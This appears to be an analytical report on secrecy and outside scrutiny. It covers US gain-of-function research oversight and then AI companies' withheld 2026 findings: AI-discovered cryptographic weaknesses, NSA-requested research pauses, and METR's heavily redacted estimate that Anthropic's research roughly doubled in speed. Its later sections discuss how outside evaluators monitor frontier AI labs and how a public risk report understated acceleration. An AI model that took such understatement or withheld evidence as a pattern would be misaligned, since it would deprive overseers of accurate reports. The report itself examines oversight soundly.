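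NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance, an American charity, to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan institute. NIH ruled that the project fell outside the 2017 review because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. According to GAO, a second-year progress report described hybrid viruses that the researchers had built. NIH saw a risk and told them to stop if any hybrid grew faster than a set limit. In September 2021 journalists who had sued NIH published about 900 pages of the project's grant records. A month later NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had been slow to report an experiment in which mice infected with a hybrid became sicker. EcoHealth denied that it had been slow.

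American law could make NIH release its own files, but it could not make the Wuhan institute do the same. NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks and never received them, even after HHS penalized the institute in 2023 by barring it from American funding for ten years.

### Accident reports and the people who see them

American laboratories must report many accidents, though mainly to officials. NIH (2026) sets out the current rules, which cover research with genetically altered material at institutions it funds. An institution has 30 days to report a significant accident or illness. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, with level 4 the strictest. An institution must immediately report a clear exposure at level 2, and a clear or possible exposure at levels 3 and 4. Anyone can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

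The Intercept, an American news site, used that law to obtain more than 5,500 pages. The pages described hundreds of incidents that had not been public, including needle injuries, spilled beakers and a sedated monkey that woke up and bit a researcher. Many involved less dangerous germs, and most did not lead to an infection. Records described in another article, The Intercept (2022), show that accidents also happen in highly secure laboratories. NIH had these reports because institutions had told it about the accidents, so the reporting rule had partly worked. But the public had no routine way to read them, and a requester has to know what to ask for and be willing to wait.

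Researchers who review published reports of infections see even less. A 2023 review in *The Lancet Microbe* found reports of 309 people infected in laboratories worldwide and 16 pathogen escapes between 2000 and 2021. The review drew on journals and news stories, and warned that this biased the count. A low figure for a country could mean that its laboratories are careful or that they report few of their accidents.

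Even an honest laboratory can miss an infection. In 1976 the American microbiologist Robert Pike published a survey of 3,921 laboratory infections, and fewer than a fifth of them followed a known accident. In most of the others, the person had simply worked with the germ and fallen ill. A rule that required reports only of accidents would therefore have missed most of these cases. NIH's draft replacement for its rules, published in August 2026, would require reports of any confirmed or potential laboratory infection, and of every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4.

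In the worst known case of concealment, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States, and some American scientists found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. An American and Russian team then mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had kept from the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

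It took 13 years and the collapse of a government to establish the cause of an outbreak in a large city. Sverdlovsk was a secret weapons site, and it would be unfair to assume that civilian laboratories hide deaths similarly. But it shows that outside experts can be misled when the people responsible choose the evidence. An accident that infected only one or two workers would be much easier to hide.

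### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged the 2017 review with the rules on dual use research and extended it to pathogens likely to cause only moderate disease. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. In a notice that June, quoted by the University of Maine, NIH ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere.

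*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, says that 40 projects were suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some scientists saw this as a sign that officials were stopping work that posed little pandemic risk.

The US Government's replacement policy of 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or the revival of an extinct pathogen. It counts creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules) as one way of making an agent more harmful. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

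Researchers must first judge whether their own proposals might fall within the ban. If one might, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep the work outside the ban. A new federal body then reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency. Agency heads can request a faster review in a public health emergency or for work critical to national security. Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose their current funding and up to five years of future funding.

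The policy addresses some of the auditors' complaints. It defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts judge to be non-trivial, which is still vague but an improvement. The new body must report publicly each year on its recommendations and provide its members' names, though the policy doesn't specify to whom. It can leave out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory security or business secrets. The US Government's summary calls the body "independent", "third-party" and "public-facing", but the funding agencies set it up and its members will include officials.

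The body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose researchers declared them safe. Suppose a laboratory wrongly declares three dangerous proposals safe and auditors pick a random quarter of all such declarations. The chance that they miss all three is

(3/4)³ ≈ 0.42

or about two in five. This is still a real improvement on 2017, when the reviewers saw only what an agency chose to send them.

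Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, was unsure what these would do. He said the possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds. In Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap the new committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table".

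Much depends on guidance from the agencies. The policy gives them 120 days to issue it in one passage and 180 days in another. The first deadline passed on 17 November 2026, and the second will pass on 16 January 2027. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page says that suspended projects will stay paused until NIH has set its own requirements.

### Private and foreign laboratories

A funding ban gives researchers a reason to look for other money, and other funders may ask for fewer reports. The policy partly addresses this by requiring institutions with federal life sciences money to report dangerous work that others pay for. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though ignoring that advice could count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. According to the policy, stopping all American work of this kind would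 take a new law. A working group will consider what to do about private research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

NIH's draft safety rules are limited in the same way, because they would apply only to institutions that take NIH money. The *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biomedical research with biohazards at those institutions, regardless of who funds the particular experiment. NIH asked the public how it might encourage other institutions to comply voluntarily.

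Nobody seems to know how much privately funded work there is. In 2022, White House officials could not tell GAO, and its auditors warned of "unknown actors in unknown locations conducting high-risk research". CDC can inspect a private laboratory that holds a select agent, but a newly made pathogen may not be on the select agent list.

The ban on funding in countries of concern removes some risk but also some information. The EcoHealth grant gave NIH yearly progress reports, a reason to set a limit on virus growth, and files that journalists could later sue for. Without a grant, the Wuhan institute would have owed the American government none of this. But the missing notebooks show that a funder can verify little when a foreign laboratory refuses to cooperate, and it is reasonable not to pay for dangerous work on those terms.

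There is little evidence that funding restrictions move such research elsewhere. The 2014 pause, the nearest precedent, is weak evidence that they don't. The two bird flu projects waited about four years and then resumed with NIH money, even though one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands and could have looked for European funding. But researchers had reason to hope that the pause would end, and a permanent ban gives them less reason to wait.

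Outsiders could check whether the scientists behind the 40 suspended projects publish similar work with private or foreign support. But this would find only published research. A company that has no federal grants and doesn't plan to publish could do the same experiments unnoticed.

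## AI companies' withheld findings in 2026

AI companies pay for most of their own research, so they seldom have a public funder to report to. But in 2026 two outside bodies saw some of their unpublished findings. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The NSA then urged the public to change its encryption, but the companies kept the code-breaking methods secret. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and gave the public an estimate. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's report.

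### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

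The NSA had issued its own warning on 2 December, advising an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a June order that had already told federal agencies to convert certain high-value systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. On 1 October the NSA (2026) had also announced further measures for national security systems, citing quantum computing.

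By then officials also had reason to worry about AI companies' progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* reposts an Axios article that traces the affair to private talks in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that this progress was unexpectedly fast. The companies withhold the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew of actual weaknesses on 1 October. A bank that expected useful quantum computers to be decades away might have seen no urgency in that day's announcement.

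### Reported pauses and proposed rules

The joint statement does not announce a pause in research. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's came to a near standstill in November. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November, and the *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

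Axios was less certain, reporting that the government had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement still describes testing models' cryptographic abilities before release as the companies' normal practice, so the pause may cover only some kinds of work, and outsiders can't tell which.

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering new rules under which people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

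A first look would go further than the voluntary review of the 1980s and would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks foreign codes may want a weakness to stay unfixed for a while. In this case the NSA warned the public, sooner than the companies had expected according to Axios. That counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot know whether it will do the same next time.

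### What outsiders can check

Neither company has named an affected algorithm. The recommended remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards, which replace older public-key methods such as RSA and, according to the companies, rest on different mathematics. The weaknesses are therefore probably in one or more of the older methods. A bank can follow the advice without knowing which methods are affected, but it would need to know to decide what to replace first.

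It is also hard to judge how serious the weaknesses are. According to Axios, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Investors had to guess what this meant for bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply after the NSA's announcement.

Outsiders can at least watch what the companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will convert their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and the most critical ones before then. Anyone can connect to a public server and see which encryption methods it offers, which is how researchers counted the servers that still accepted export-strength keys. If the companies meet their deadline, that will be decent evidence that they believe their own findings, but it won't show that the findings are correct.

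A company can sometimes prove a code-breaking result without revealing the method. If it could factor numbers as large as those used in RSA, it could factor one chosen by somebody else, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying. But this would reveal which algorithm was in danger, and it works only for attacks that can be carried out in practice. For a theoretical attack, a few independent cryptographers would have to read the work in confidence, as five did with Skipjack in 1993. The joint statement mentions no such panel. It offers as evidence that two companies found weaknesses separately, which would be useful confirmation if they had found the same ones, but it doesn't say whether they did.

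### Whether to restrict the research

The case for withholding the methods is strong. An attacker could use a published method as soon as it worked, while defenders need years to replace their systems. New encryption also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Axios reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and noted that AI companies are responsible for their own security.

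On a podcast quoted by Reuters, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it, and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". This is a reasonable argument for letting officials help decide what to disclose, but it doesn't show that they should stop the research.

Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry heavyweights and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the joint statement cites, argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and told Reuters that foreign companies would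 do the work that Americans could not.

Soghoian is surely right about a permanent monopoly, but a temporary one could be worth having if it lasted until most systems were safe. It probably won't last that long. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Even if the true gap is several times longer, rivals could find the same weaknesses well before the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031. GCHQ's secret discoveries stayed ahead of public research for two to six years, and AI companies seem to have much less time.

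Pausing the research also differs from withholding its results, because a pause stops the testing itself. AI models could be used to look for weaknesses in the post-quantum standards as well as the old methods, and the public needs to know soon if the replacements are weak too. If the pause covers that work, leading American companies have stopped testing the systems that the NSA is telling everyone to adopt. This seems the best argument against a general pause, and it applies even if publication is as dangerous as claimed.

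Requiring security clearances would exclude researchers as well as restrict topics. Some non-American cryptographers fear that the government will classify their work and bar them from reading it, according to Reuters. American AI companies employ experts from around the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to American colleagues. Government contractors often need clearances, but officials have rarely required them for theoretical science.

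### METR's estimate of faster research

METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI development, which is harder to measure than a weakness in a cipher. If AI helps a company build better AI, each new model may arrive sooner than the last, and outsiders who see only released models will notice late. Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and applying it requires measuring the acceleration.

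According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data.

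*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and did not receive them, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. NIST, in contrast, runs the face recognition software it tests.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

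| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR saw two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or those models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

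METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on this. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Working 12 times faster doesn't necessarily make models improve 12 times faster, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

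### What readers can verify

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it did and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

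Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded in a post quoted by Brinsa that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and both favor removing the same details, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its lead.

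The redactions matter most for judging whether research will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might prevent further acceleration. Readers therefore largely have to take on trust METR's conclusion that it had seen none.

Readers can check more about the past. Anyone can test released models, but Mowshowitz points out that their scores alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look much more likely. METR published a chart that includes those scores, but it didn't run the unreleased models itself, and readers can't run them either.

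Outsiders can also infer things from figures the company chooses to publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His colleagues disagreed about the modelling, and the calculation assumes that a line of code was worth as much as before. It also measures researchers' output rather than how fast the models improve, so it only loosely supports METR's estimate.

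A cryptographic attack either works or doesn't, so one competent and honest reviewer can settle the main question. METR, by contrast, said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts might have reached a different figure from the same data, so withholding evidence does more harm in a case like this, even if everyone trusts the reviewer completely. METR itself acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

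### Two versions of the August risk report

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR was able to compare this with a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

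In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was not false, because it matched the company's central estimate, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out the company's own doubt. Only somebody who had read both versions could have noticed the omission. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

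Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the acceleration study alongside Anthropic's safety policy. Her own view, which Mowshowitz quotes, was that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

An earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, by METR (2026), also found a discrepancy, in that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, and it said the report's own evidence was inadequate to establish that conclusion. It published its original review alongside an updated one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

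### What private reviewers need

Reviewers of a company's secret work need to be independent of that company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. METR meets that condition and took no fee, so it has no obvious financial reason to please Anthropic. But it still depends on Anthropic for access, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

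They also need enough access to test what the company tells them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

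The right to publish is essential, but it doesn't guarantee that readers will see much. Anthropic had the power to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. That review relied only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the acceleration study drew on far more sensitive data and lost most of its best evidence. An unredacted review may therefore mean only that the reviewers saw little worth hiding, so readers need to know what access the reviewers had as well as what the company cut.

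Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, she says, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She adds that competing companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. A company that doesn't publish a useful safety method therefore keeps it from rivals whose models may need it. It may do this for commercial reasons, or just because papers take time to write. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and her own team did not publish the prompts it used in an earlier investigation.

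Both sides have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, set this out formally. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs to know, with *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ the same things the other way round. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

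An evaluator may need to examine a model's training data, which the owner wants to hide from competitors. The owner may want to know the test questions, which the evaluator has to hide so that the owner can't train the model on the answers. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements seldom protect the evaluator's information. NIST's face recognition tests protect both sides' information. METR's embedded team has weaker protection because it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, where the company could in principle watch what it looks at.

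Some conflicts between secrecy and scrutiny are easy to solve. Evaluators need to know that the model they tested is the one customers use, but the owner may not want to reveal how the versions differ. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would show whether two models were the same without describing either.

Companies also have reason to worry that their secrets could be stolen from evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. Each organisation that holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target, so a few well-protected reviewers may be safer than many.

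METR can't make a company answer its questions or change its plans. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full acceleration report and to subpoena Anthropic for what else it knows. Lawmakers could read the redacted evidence without publishing it and demand similar evidence from companies that have not given METR access. Anthropic's acceleration currently gets the most scrutiny partly because Anthropic agreed to the study, and readers have no comparable estimate for its rivals.
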